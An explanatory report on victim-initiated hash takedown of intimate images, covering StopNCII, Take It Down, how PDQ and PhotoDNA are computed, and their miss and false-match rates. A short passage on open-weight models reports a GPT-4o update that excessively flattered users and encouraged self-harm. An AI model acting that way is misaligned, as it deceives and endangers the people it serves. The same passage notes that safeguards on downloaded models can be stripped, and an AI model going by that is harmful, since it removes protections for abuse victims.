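# Hash-based takedown started by victims, and whether it can limit harm from generative AI

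## What victim-initiated hash takedown is

Victim-initiated hash takedown is a way for people to get intimate images of themselves removed from online platforms without sending the images to anyone. The person in the image uses their own phone or computer to make a hash, which is a short digital fingerprint of the image. Platforms receive the hash and use it to search for copies.

Suppose a woman ends a relationship, and her former partner threatens to post a nude photograph she once sent him. She opens StopNCII.org, a free service that a British charity runs for adults anywhere in the world, and selects the photograph. Software in her browser computes the photograph's hash and sends only the hash, so the photograph stays on her phone and nobody at the charity sees it. She can delete the photograph afterwards. Weeks later the man tries to post it on Instagram, which has agreed to check uploads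 against StopNCII's list. Instagram computes a hash of his upload, finds that it matches hers, and blocks the post.

The outcome depends on the victim having a copy of the image to hash, and on the perpetrator posting it to a platform that checks for matches. StopNCII.org's *FAQ* says the service works only on the platforms of companies that have agreed to use its list, and does not cover encrypted messaging.

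### The abuse and the fingerprints

Intimate image abuse means sharing, or threatening to share, a sexual or nude image of a person without their consent. This definition is close to the one in the *Statement* (2026) from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which sets out its decision to recommend hash matching to certain services. Many sources call the material NCII, for non-consensual intimate imagery. Newspapers long preferred the term "revenge porn", but *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (Iyengar and Nain, 2019), written for Facebook, described the abuse as sexual violence whose motives include control and extortion.

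StopNCII accepts deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures of real people, on the same terms as photographs, provided that the person depicted has a copy. The image must show nudity, underwear or sexual activity, so some abusive images don't qualify. *Inside Facebook's efforts to stop revenge porn before it spreads* (Solon and Ingram, 2019) reports the case of a woman in India whose harasser sent her family and employer a picture of her in a swimming pool with a man, both fully clothed. The picture was damaging in her community, but StopNCII's criteria would exclude it.

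Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means sexual images of people under 18. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) points out that consent is irrelevant to CSAM and that some legal definitions cover a wholly synthetic child, whereas NCII requires a real, identifiable adult. The distinction depends on the person's age in the picture, so a thirty-year-old woman with a nude photograph of herself at sixteen needs a different service from StopNCII.

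A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. Two kinds are used against abuse imagery. With a cryptographic hash, altering one pixel produces a completely different string, so equal hashes mean, for practical purposes, identical files, and any edited copy goes undetected. With a perceptual hash, a small change to the picture changes the string slightly or not at all, so the hash of a resized or recompressed copy stays close to the original's. Software declares a match if the distance between two hashes is within a chosen limit, called the match threshold. Loosening the threshold reduces missed matches, where an altered copy goes undetected, but increases false matches, where unrelated pictures are matched.

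Neither kind of hash recognises people or things. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) illustrates this with hamburgers. Two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. The same applies to faces, so if the man in the example uses software to fabricate a new nude picture of his former partner, its hash will not match the one she submitted.

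### From expert lists to hashing at home

Hash matching of abuse images began with CSAM, and victims had no part in running it. During the 2000s the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the main US child protection centre, reviewed millions of images and saw many of them recur across cases. Cryptographic hashes were a poor way to find these copies because online services routinely resize posted pictures, which changes the hash. Microsoft researchers and the image forensics specialist Hany Farid developed a perceptual hash called PhotoDNA, which Microsoft donated to NCMEC on 15 December 2009 (Microsoft, 2009). It initially targeted only images of the gravest abuse of children whom NCMEC and the police had confirmed to be pre-pubescent.

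Farid, in *Lessons learned from two decades of combatting CSAM*, explains why PhotoDNA targeted known images. Victims said that the continued circulation of the images caused them lifelong trauma, and finding copies was technically feasible, while recognising every abusive image was not. Every later scheme has also been limited to known images. Under PhotoDNA, experts started the process and saw the image. According to a feature that Microsoft (2009) published with the donation, NCMEC assigned hashes to known abuse images, and online services then compared them with the pictures they held. The resulting hash bank, a shared database of hashes, contained verified hashes, meaning that someone had judged each source image to be abusive before its hash was added.

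Facebook extended matching to images of adults in April 2017. According to *Using Technology to Protect Intimate Images and Help Build a Safe Community* (Davis, 2017), anyone could report an intimate image for trained staff to review, and if they removed it, software blocked further attempts to share it on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. Victims could now start the process, but only after the image had been posted, and an employee had to look at it.

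That November, Facebook ran a pilot in Australia to block images before they were posted. Davis describes the steps in *The Facts*. Someone who feared that a picture of them would be posted filled in a form on the website of the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, and sent the picture to themselves on Messenger to identify it to Facebook. The Commissioner's office alerted Facebook without seeing the picture. A Facebook employee then opened, checked and hashed it. Facebook kept the hash and deleted the picture once the person had removed it from the Messenger thread.

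The victim could therefore act first, but only by showing a stranger the picture they wanted nobody to see. Much of the press ridiculed the idea, though some victims and support groups defended it. Nicole Brzyski, whose former partner had posted intimate pictures of her, told Solon and Ingram that she never submitted them: "Who knows who is looking at them?" In March 2019 Iyengar and Nain conceded that use had been "relatively low", partly because few victims knew of the programme and partly because they worried about sending pictures to strangers. They gave no figure, and their explanation was based on a small study in which Facebook's researchers spoke to support groups in eight countries and to ten people in the United States who had reported such images. The company still acted on the complaint about strangers seeing the pictures. Meta's *NCII pilot history* records that the pilot's work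 went into StopNCII in 2021.

StopNCII opened in December of that year. The Revenge Porn Helpline, part of the British charity SWGfL, runs it, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, contributed money and engineering. *Strengthening Our Efforts Against the Spread of Non-Consensual Intimate Images* (Davis, 2021) describes the main change, which was to move the hashing onto the victim's device. The person under threat starts the process, and nobody else sees the picture at that stage. Because the hash no longer came from one company's reviewers, other companies could use it too, although only Facebook and Instagram took part at launch.

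In the Facebook pilot, a person checked each picture before its hash went into use. StopNCII never receives the picture, so it cannot verify a hash before adding it to its bank, and a mistaken or malicious submission gets in as easily as an honest one. The check happens only after an upload matches a hash. According to Revenge Porn Helpline's *StopNCII.org has launched*, the platform then moderates the image and removes it if it meets the criteria. A moderator may therefore see the picture, but only if somebody tries to post it.

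NCMEC built the equivalent for images of minors, called Take It Down, again with initial funding from Meta. The service began running at the end of December 2022 and had received more than 200 cases by the time NCMEC (2023) announced it on 27 February 2023. Facebook, Instagram, Pornhub, OnlyFans and the social app Yubo were the first to take part. Users can stay anonymous, and NCMEC promises on its *Take It Down* page that only the hash leaves the device. A teenager can therefore add a hash to an NCMEC list without an analyst looking at the picture, which the PhotoDNA arrangement of 2009 did not allow. A handout from NCMEC (2026) describes the same Take It Down procedure. The service is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the American law of May 2025 that requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

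### Making, first posting and reposting

Somebody might stop the harm at any of three points: when a person makes an image, when a person first posts it, or when others repost it.

Hash matching works best against reposting, because by then there is a copy of the picture to hash. Michaela Zehara, a fitness trainer in Los Angeles, told Solon and Ingram that an account in her name had posted nude pictures of her on Instagram. She and dozens of friends reported it, and the pictures came down in about 20 minutes. She had no way of knowing who had taken screenshots, and her former boyfriend still had the originals. Hashes of those pictures could have stopped many later uploads, but her friends and family had already seen the pictures in the first 20 minutes. Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of global safety, said in Refinery29's *Facebook Wants To Stop Revenge Porn Before It Begins* (2018) that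 once people the victim cares about have seen the picture, "the devastation and initial harm has already happened".

A hash can block the first posting of an image only if it reaches the platform before the image does. The victim must therefore expect the posting and have a copy, a limit that Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* also notes. Someone who took the photograph and sent it to a partner often meets both conditions, but someone whom a partner secretly filmed does not. The target of a synthetic image usually learns that it exists only when somebody posts it or passes it on. An exception is when a blackmailer sends the fake along with the threat, because the victim then has a copy to hash.

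For synthetic images, it would be better to intervene when they are made. Nudification tools can turn an ordinary social media photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse requests for such images. Mai and colleagues describe how these companies detect malicious prompts and block illegal outputs as they occur. But much of the abuse uses models that no company operates.

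### Why developers cannot control an open-weight model after release

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it generates. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls a model open-weight if anyone can download its weights. A downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware, so the developer doesn't see the request or the resulting picture.

The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version, which it could do because the model ran on its own servers. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month, and withdrawing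 it would not have affected the copies people already had.

Filters fail for a similar reason. A developer can package a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call it trivial for the user to switch off. Refusal training is harder to remove, but users with enough data and effort can undo any such safeguard by training the model further. People can also train image models further with LoRAs, which Mai and colleagues describe as small add-on files that a person can train on consumer hardware from a few pictures and share separately from the model. They cite a count of 35,000 such variants on public hosting sites, all capable of producing non-consensual images of individuals. Open release also weakens labelling, since it undermines any assurance that generated content carries a reliable mark of its origin, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

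Abusers use open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that the Stable Diffusion family of image models was the main source of nudified pictures on 4chan, and that the video model Wan accounted for 61.0% of the videos of celebrities and 70.7% of those of other people. Video models like Wan can animate a single photograph, so people without a public profile can also become targets. 4chan is only one forum, and its users may be more technically able than most abusers.

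The making of these images is therefore only partly out of reach. Authorities can pursue the operators of nudification websites, for which Mai and colleagues cite a figure of over 40 million unique visitors a month. Developers can keep harmful material out of the training data before release, and hosting sites can delete add-on files. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that measures to reduce harm could cut AI-made intimate images substantially without a ban on powerful open-weight models, and does not regard such models as harmful on balance. These are reasons to keep working on the making of images, but none of these measures affects a capable model that someone has already downloaded. For images made with such copies, the practical question is how much harm victims and platforms can still prevent when the images are first posted and when they are reposted.

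Several kinds of evidence help assess whether victim-initiated hash takedown can limit harm from generative AI. Tests of hash algorithms give error rates, but only for images the testers chose. Security experiments can show that an attack works without showing that anyone has used it. Operators publish counts. For example, SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*, from November 2025, reports 2 million images and over 785,000 cases. These counts measure how many people turn to the service, not how many postings it stopped. Audits come closer to measuring its effect, because an outsider reports an image and watches what the platform does, but they usually cover few images and few platforms. Interviews are the best source on why victims use or avoid a scheme, but a poor source on how many do either. Regulators' records show what the law required of companies and what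 the companies reported back, which may differ from what a victim experienced.

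## How image fingerprints are computed, and how often they err

PhotoDNA and PDQ are the two perceptual hashes that matter most here. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA and has never published the full method. Facebook released PDQ as open code in August 2019. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), PDQ draws heavily on an older open-source hash, pHash, although Facebook built it from scratch. Both methods reduce a picture to a coarse pattern of light and dark. Even when nobody is trying to fool them, they miss cropped copies and occasionally match unrelated photographs.

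### A 16-bit hash worked by hand

Suppose a program converts a photograph to shades of grey, shrinks it to a four-by-four grid of squares, and records the brightness of each square from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It then finds the median, the value with half the squares above it and half below. Each square brighter than the median becomes a 1, and each darker square becomes a 0. The table shows an invented picture, row by row, before and after an app compresses it.

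| Original brightness | Bits | Brightness after compression | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 190, 60, 50 | 1100 | 198, 191, 62, 49 | 1100 |
| 210, 40, 70, 180 | 1001 | 209, 42, 69, 181 | 1001 |
| 98, 110, 90, 80 | 1100 | 91, 111, 95, 79 | 0110 |
| 30, 130, 120, 20 | 0110 | 31, 128, 121, 22 | 0110 |

The original median is 94, so the hash is 1100 1001 1100 0110. Brightening the whole picture by 20 would raise the median by 20, and no bit would change. Compression alters every square slightly, but only the two squares closest to the median cross it. The new hash therefore differs from the old one in two bits, so the Hamming distance, which is the number of differing bits, is 2.

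Mirroring the picture changes the hash far more. It becomes 0011 1001 0011 0110, which differs from the original in eight of 16 bits. Two random 16-bit strings also differ in eight bits on average, so the program cannot distinguish the mirrored copy from an unrelated picture.

With a match threshold of 2, the program would recognise the compressed copy. But 137 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings differ from any given string in at most two bits, so about one random string in 478 would match by chance. A platform with millions of uploads needs a much longer hash.

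### PDQ

PDQ produces 256 bits. Hypha's *Similarity at scale*, an explainer with a diagram of the process, sets out the steps:

1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and converts it to greyscale.
2. It blurs the result and shrinks it again, to 64 by 64.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad sweeps of light and dark to fine ripples. Each pattern gets a number for how strongly it appears in the picture.
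4. It keeps a 16-by-16 block of these numbers, for the broadest patterns, and discards the rest.
5. It compares each of the 256 numbers with their median and writes 1 if the number is higher and 0 if it isn't.

Resizing and compression mostly disturb fine detail, which step 4 discards. The PDQ documentation recommends treating two hashes as a match if their Hamming distance is 31 or less, which allows up to 12% of the bits to differ.

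PDQ also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100. A picture that is mostly one flat colour has few features to hash and is more likely to match something unrelated, as Ofcom notes. The documentation recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or less, so a victim with a very plain picture could get no usable hash.

### PhotoDNA

Outsiders know about PhotoDNA from its creators' general descriptions and from leaked software. Steinebach (2024) reconstructs the likely procedure in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*. The software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and covers it with 36 overlapping squares, each six pixels wide. In each square, it measures the edges (places where brightness changes sharply) and adds them up separately for four directions, depending on whether the picture gets brighter to the right, to the left, downwards or upwards.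 The four sums from each of the 36 squares make 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255.

Because a PhotoDNA hash consists of 144 numbers rather than single bits, researchers usually compare two hashes by Euclidean distance. They subtract each number in one hash from its counterpart in the other, square the differences, add them and take the square root. Microsoft has not disclosed which distance measure or threshold it uses. Steinebach suggests a threshold between 150 and 175, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 13 to 15 in each number.

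### Video

One way to hash a video is to hash its frames as separate images. PhotoDNA for Video, released in 2018, picks out frames and computes a PhotoDNA hash for each. vPDQ, a PDQ-based method that Meta distributes with PDQ, matches two videos by how many similar frames they share. At one frame a second, a ten-minute video would need 600 hashes.

Facebook's other video method, TMK+PDQF, computes one signature for the whole video. It resamples the video to 15 frames a second, describes each frame with a variant of PDQ, and combines the descriptions into weighted averages that keep some timing information. The signature is 258 kilobytes, about 8,000 times the size of a PDQ hash. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested it on 3,366 child abuse videos from Australian police cases. It recognised every video after a change of format, scale or bitrate (the amount of data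 per second). But adding a five-second title screen at the start pushed most videos below the recommended score, and cropping away more than a fifth of the picture made a match unlikely.

Some hash banks hold only cryptographic hashes for video, probably because they are easy to store, compute and look up. An MD5 hash, a common type, takes up 16 bytes whatever the length of the video, any phone or server can compute it, and searching a list for it is quick. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023), published by GIFCT, an industry body that shares hashes of terrorist content, also describes the precision of such hashes as very high. But a victim's video will no longer match if someone trims a second from it or sends it through an app that compresses it again.

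### Which ordinary edits cause missed matches

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, measured how much common edits change a PDQ hash. They edited each of 250,000 Flickr photographs in seven ways and compared every edited copy with its original. The table converts their averages into bits for comparison with the threshold of 31.

| Edit | Average PDQ distance, out of 256 |
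|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 |
| Small Windows thumbnail | 18 |
| Watermark, a tenth of the picture's height | 26 |
| Crop of 5% from each side | 83 |
| Black border, 30 pixels wide | 101 |
| Mirroring | 127 |

PDQ works well on pictures that platforms have altered automatically, but poorly after edits that move the content within the frame. A crop or border shifts everything relative to the edges, which changes the broad wave patterns the hash is based on. This matters for intimate images because phone screenshots often add bars above and below the picture, and people crop screenshots without meaning to evade a hash. A platform can reduce the problem by trimming borders and also hashing a mirrored version of each upload, but this takes more computation and creates more chances for a false match.

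Dalins and colleagues ran similar tests on material much closer to real use: 225,887 child abuse images from ten police investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96% stayed within a distance of 30 from the original. Adding small text rarely mattered, but a solid logo a quarter as wide as the picture's shorter side caused PDQ to miss just over half of the copies. Cropping was a weakness, as it was with holiday photographs. Removing even less than 5% of a picture could take it past the threshold, and beyond about 20% the distances looked almost random.

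### What moving the threshold does

Steinebach measured the trade-off between missed and false matches in PhotoDNA. He deliberately chose a hard test set, 2,000 photographs of a group of cheerleaders in similar poses, and scaled each picture to 400 pixels long. He then compressed, resized and cropped the pictures, and compared the unedited ones with one another.

| Threshold | Found after heavy compression | Found after losing 9 rows and columns | Found after losing 19 | Pictures with a false match |
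|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.7% | 16.45% | 0% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.55% | 55.95% | 0% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96.15% | 0.75% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 38.35% | 0.6% |

At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA missed five out of six pictures cropped by nine rows of pixels, only about 2% of a 400-pixel side. At 225 it found nearly all of them, but unrelated pictures began to match. No threshold worked well for a deeper crop, since even 300 missed most copies.

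Results like these depend heavily on the pictures, so a single "robustness to cropping" figure for PhotoDNA would mean little. Steinebach applied the same nine-row crop to 40,000 images of everyday scenes from the COCO collection, most of them 640 pixels long. By his counts, 87% of those stayed within 150, compared with 16% of the cheerleader images. He also found that the hash had no built-in resistance to mirroring or rotation, although Microsoft announced an update in 2023 to deal with both.

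The right threshold depends on what happens after a match. If the platform deletes pictures automatically, a false match removes an innocent post. If a moderator looks first, a false match wastes the moderator's time and shows them a stranger's picture, which may be private. A missed match leaves the victim's image online. Steinebach considers 150 to 175 a good compromise on his test sets, but expects that services checking billions of images may need a lower threshold, which would miss more edited copies.

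### Why unrelated photographs match

If PDQ hashes were random strings, false matches would never happen in practice. Two random 256-bit strings differ in 128 places on average. The chance that they differ in 31 or fewer is the number of ways to choose up to 31 positions out of 256, divided by the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, which is roughly 10⁻³⁷.

The PDQ fingerprints of two different photographs usually differ about as much as two random strings would. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million pairs of different Flickr photographs and found an average distance of 128 bits, with a spread almost the same as that of random strings. The closest pair was 10 bits apart, well within the threshold, whereas the closest of 50 million random pairs would be about 84 bits apart. That pair may not be a true error, because the researchers had removed only byte-for-byte duplicates, and it could be two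 versions of one photograph. They also compared different photographs that had undergone the same edit, with 12.5 million pairs for each edit, and found no PDQ pair closer than 52 bits.

People compose photographs in similar ways. A portrait, for example, usually has a face near the centre, lit from above, against a plainer background. Hashes of portraits therefore tend to share bits, and knowing some of the bits helps to predict others, so a 256-bit hash distinguishes far fewer pictures than its length suggests.

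Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a USENIX Security paper, measured this effect in NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash computed by a neural network. Apple designed NeuralHash to find CSAM in photographs uploaded to iCloud, but dropped its plan to use it after criticism. With an ideal 96-bit hash, the first match between two different images would be expected after about 280 trillion images. In photographs without people, each bit was a 1 about half the time, as it should be, but in photographs of faces, 30 of the 96 bits were clearly skewed towards 0 or 1. That bias alone would cut the expected number to about 12 trillion. Many bits were also correlated, and in practice the first false match between unedited face photographs came after about 70,000 images.

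The researchers hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities and found 12 false matches, in which two visibly different pictures had identical hashes. An equally large set of pictures without people produced none. Heavily blurred photographs produced 270 false matches, presumably because blurring removes what distinguishes one face from another. Apple reproduced the results and told the researchers it was looking for solutions.

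The researchers then ran PhotoDNA, using leaked code, on the same unblurred faces. At a threshold of 150, one pair of photos of different people matched. At 175, 32 pairs did. Steinebach had seen no false matches at either setting, but he had used fewer images and far fewer portraits. The researchers say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

In a set of celebrity photographs, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 that they thought should match another picture in the set. PhotoDNA failed to match 24.1% of these at a threshold of 150, and 17.8% at 175. NeuralHash failed on 64.7%, though this test counted only exact matches, while Apple's design also allowed for near ones. Steinebach's miss rate for compressed copies at a threshold of 150 was just over 1%. Much of the gap may come from what each test counted as a copy. Steinebach made his copies from known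 originals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel included identical pictures and filtered versions, but also separate photographs of the same person in a very similar pose. A hash that fails to link two separate photographs is arguably working as intended, so 24.1% probably overstates how often PhotoDNA misses a real copy.

### The "1 in 50 billion" claim

Policy documents often cite a much lower error rate. In 2023 the European Commission reported that PhotoDNA's rate of false positives was "estimated at no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the estimate to written testimony that Hany Farid, one of PhotoDNA's creators, gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2019. The testimony does not explain how the figure was obtained. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had set the same figure as a requirement in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. They wanted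 a technology that would misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion and correctly classify at least 99%. This design target may later have been reported as a result, but no published evidence settles the point.

Steinebach discusses an even lower figure, a false match rate below 1 in 1 trillion, which he attributes to an NCMEC study. He suspects that it mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions. Apple also used "one in one trillion" for its NeuralHash system, but as the yearly chance of wrongly flagging an account, and flagging required around 30 matching images.

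The PhotoDNA claim has no stated method, but a more basic problem is that the unit behind "one in 50 billion" is unclear. The rate could refer to comparisons between two hashes or to images checked against a platform's whole hash bank. A hypothetical platform that receives 100 million uploads a day and checks each against 2 million hashes, about the number StopNCII reported in late 2025, would make 200 trillion comparisons a day.

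| Meaning of "1 in 50 billion" | Calculation | False matches a day |
|---|---|---|
| Per comparison | 200 trillion ÷ 50 billion | 4,000 |
| Per image checked | 100 million ÷ 50 billion | 0.002 |

On the first reading, the platform would need staff to handle false matches every day, while on the second it would get about one false match every 500 days.

The face test allows a rough check of the official claim. Comparing 202,599 photographs with one another takes about 20 billion comparisons. One false match at a threshold of 150 is about 1 in 20 billion comparisons, and 32 at a threshold of 175 is about 1 in 640 million. If the official claim is per comparison, the rate at the stricter setting is within a factor of three of it, but one false match is too few to show whether PhotoDNA meets the claim. The rate at the looser setting is about 80 times the claimed rate. If the claim is per image,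 as the wording of the 2008 requirement suggests, PhotoDNA fails it by a huge margin, because two of roughly 200,000 images had a false match even at the stricter setting. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel make the comparison per image and conclude that the true rates are many orders of magnitude higher than the claim.

Their projections also use a per-image rate. In a collection of 100 million face photographs, they estimate that 0.51% would falsely match at least one other at a threshold of 150, and 16.1% at 175. These percentages assume that a service compares every image with every other. A platform with a bank of 2 million hashes makes one-fiftieth as many comparisons for each upload. Applying the measured rates to the illustrative platform gives about 10,000 false matches a day at 150 and about 310,000 at 175. These totals would hold only if all the uploads and all the images in the bank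 were as alike as celebrity portraits.

The platform could make 310,000 errors and still advertise that it had classified 99.7% of uploads correctly. For this reason, Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021), in *Do You See What I See?*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington, call such accuracy figures practically meaningless. They recommend measuring precision, the share of matches that are correct, and recall, the share of real copies that the system finds, instead. Suppose 1,000 of the day's uploads are real copies and the software finds them all. With 4,000 false matches, its precision is 20%, so four out of five pictures that reach a moderator are not real copies. With 0.002 false matches, its precision is almost 100%.

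No public test is large enough to establish how often ordinary photographs produce false matches. The test on photographs without people found none in 20 billion comparisons, but that result is statistically compatible with a rate that would produce up to about 30,000 false matches a day on the illustrative platform. The evidence for PDQ is weaker, because McKeown and Buchanan made only 50 million comparisons, a tiny fraction of what that platform would make in a day. Platforms could publish better numbers from their own logs. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's report of a 0.12% false positive rate for 2024 in the European Union, but that figure is what remained after appeals, so it does not measure how often the hashes alone were wrong.

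### From celebrity faces to intimate images

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel chose faces partly because abuse images often contain them. They asked organisations that hold CSAM to let them test on real material, but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper. They acknowledge that their celebrity collection is narrow. Most of the pictures are frontal portraits with little background, and over 70% show white people.

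Celebrity portraits of this kind probably match one another by mistake more often than intimate images would. People take intimate pictures in different rooms, from different distances and in different positions, and these differences affect a hash of the whole frame. The face may fill only a small part of the picture or be missing. The false match rate for intimate images should therefore lie between the rates for celebrity portraits and for photographs without people.

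But intimate images also have conventions, such as the mirror selfie and the webcam frame, and there is some direct evidence that sexual images resemble one another. Dalins and colleagues calculated how often each PDQ bit was a 1 in the police images, in about 322,000 lawful pornographic images and in about 596,000 general photographs. Some bits took one value more often than the other, most noticeably in the police images. The researchers attribute this to features that recur within a genre, as head and shoulders do in passport photographs. They did not count false matches, so the size of the effect is unknown.

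If similar-looking images do produce more false matches, the uploads most likely to match a bank of intimate images by mistake are other people's intimate images, including those that adults have willingly posted on sites that allow them. Such a site could see far more false matches per million uploads than a general photo-sharing service using the same hash and threshold.

It is safer to generalize from the results on missed matches, because compression and cropping do much the same thing to any picture, and PDQ performed broadly the same on the police images as on the Flickr photographs. A victim can expect a perceptual hash to find a resized or recompressed copy nearly every time, but it will often miss a cropped copy or a screenshot with a border around it. If someone took several photographs of her on the same evening, she would need to hash each one, because the hash of one would match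 another only by luck.

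## How a victim's hash reaches the platforms

### A StopNCII case from start to finish

To use StopNCII, a person must meet five conditions listed on its home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*. She must be the person in the image, be over 18 now, have been at least 18 in the image, still have the file, and appear nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act. Nobody can submit a picture on another person's behalf. The online form, *Create Your Case*, also excludes commercial or professional pictures, audio recordings, screenshots of text conversations and the original photograph behind a deepfake. If a man uses a nudification tool on a woman's holiday photo, she can hash the fake but not the original, which she and her friends may have posted innocently.

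Before a victim submits, she confirms that she is the person in the files and that she was over 18 at the time. StopNCII takes her word for this. It collects no name or identity document, and it has no picture to compare with one.

A victim can select up to 20 files per case, each no larger than 500 megabytes. Her browser then hashes photographs with PDQ and PhotoDNA and videos with MD5. To work around weaknesses in these methods, the *FAQ* advises a victim who has only a screenshot to remove any border without cutting into the picture. It also advises taking a few screenshots of a video and hashing those, because videos usually appear online with a still thumbnail. A screenshot can match the thumbnail even if someone has trimmed the video and so changed its MD5 hash, but only if the platform shows nearly the same frame.

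When she submits the case, she receives a case number. She needs this number and the password she set to access the case later. SWGfL cannot recover either one if she loses it, because it has no other way to identify her.

SWGfL then puts the hashes in its bank. Under its *Privacy Notice Summary* (2026), it shares them with every platform in the scheme and every one that joins later, and the victim cannot choose among them. This helps if the perpetrator tries a site she hadn't thought of, but a woman who fears a post on Instagram also has to let SWGfL share her hashes with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub.

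Platforms compare new uploads with the hashes. Copies already on a platform are harder to find because the company must have kept hashes of old posts or compute them now. *How StopNCII.org Works* promises periodic searches, but NCMEC warns users of Take It Down that platforms may have limited ability to remove older posts. StopNCII advises anyone whose picture is already online to report it to the platform first.

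After a match, the platform checks the upload against its own policy on intimate images and removes it if it breaks that policy. StopNCII's descriptions of this step vary. One answer in the *FAQ* describes a match as leading directly to removal, while another includes a review first. SWGfL's *New Industry Partners Join StopNCII.org* (December 2022) describes moderation followed by a block across all partner platforms, which is hard to reconcile with each company applying its own rules. None of these descriptions specifies whether the upload stays visible during review. This could matter more to the victim than the final decision, since her family may see the picture within minutes.

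She can look up the case to see whether a platform has blocked the image, although updates may take three to five days. She can also withdraw the case. SWGfL then deletes the hashes and instructs the platforms to do the same, but a platform that has already found that the image breaks its rules may keep removing it. Withdrawal covers the whole case, so she cannot withdraw just one picture out of 20. If she has lost her password, she cannot withdraw the case, and according to the *FAQ*, staff cannot remove hashes on request.

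| Party | What it holds | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The image, unless she deletes it; the case number and password | Whether a platform has blocked a match |
| SWGfL | The hashes, the case number and a scrambled password; an email address for about three days if she gives one; IP addresses in server logs for up to 30 days | No picture at any stage |
| Participating platform | The hashes | Any matching upload, and the account that posted it |

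### Take It Down and Report Remove

Take It Down follows nearly the same steps for images of under-18s, because StopNCII shared its hashing technology with NCMEC, according to StopNCII's *Supporters* page. NCMEC warns users not to download an image in order to submit it, presumably because copying a sexual image of a minor can itself be a crime. A girl who has only seen a fake nude of herself on a classmate's phone therefore has nothing to hash and would have to report it another way, such as through NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC also warns users not to post the image themselves afterwards, since matching software cannot distinguish a victim from a harasser and a match could get the victim's own account blocked.

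Britain also has a service, Report Remove, that works differently. Childline, a counselling service for children, runs it with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds CSAM and gets it taken down. A young person sends in the image or a link to it, and an IWF analyst views it before hashing it. According to the IWF's *Report Remove*, the service offers removal only if the image is illegal, so someone has to judge whether it is. The child must therefore show a stranger the picture, as adults did in Facebook's Australian pilot, although the stranger works for the charity and not for the platform.

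A platform that receives an IWF hash knows that a trained person has looked at the source image and judged it illegal. It can reasonably block matches automatically, and the main risk is a false match. A match with a StopNCII hash shows only that an upload resembles a file somebody submitted. The submitter might be a politician's aide trying to remove an embarrassing news photograph, or a rival of an OnlyFans performer trying to get her pictures blocked. A moderator would reject the match on the news photograph at a glance. The performer's picture is harder to judge because it is intimate and nothing in it shows whether she agreed to its publication.

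Viewing every image in advance would do less for adults than it does for children, because an analyst can often tell from a picture alone whether it is CSAM, but not whether an adult consented. An analyst looking at StopNCII submissions could remove news photographs and pictures of pets. Checking consent would mean establishing who submitted the picture, perhaps by comparing the face with an identity document, and the victim would lose her anonymity as well as her privacy.

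Viewing images in advance would also be slow. At one minute each, the 2 million images that StopNCII reported in late 2025 would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person. With StopNCII, nobody spends time on pictures that never surface. The delay and the exposure come later, when a picture turns up on a platform. If it turns up on five platforms, five moderators may have to look at it, whereas with Report Remove one analyst's judgement can serve all five. StopNCII's order seems better for an adult who has only received a threat, because the hash has to arrive before the picture is posted, and the picture may never be posted.

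### Hashes in different formats

Platforms can use a shared bank only if they can read its hashes. In 2024 Microsoft added PhotoDNA to a bank that had used PDQ for photographs, and StopNCII says the change let more platforms take part. Many companies already ran PhotoDNA to find CSAM, so they could check a second list without installing a second method. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, began using the hashes that September, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025), a Bloomberg report.

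However, calculating a PhotoDNA hash requires the image itself, and a PDQ hash is not enough. StopNCII never had the image and tells victims they may delete it. An image that a victim hashed in 2022 therefore has no PhotoDNA hash, and a platform that runs only PhotoDNA cannot find it, unless she kept the file and opened a new case.

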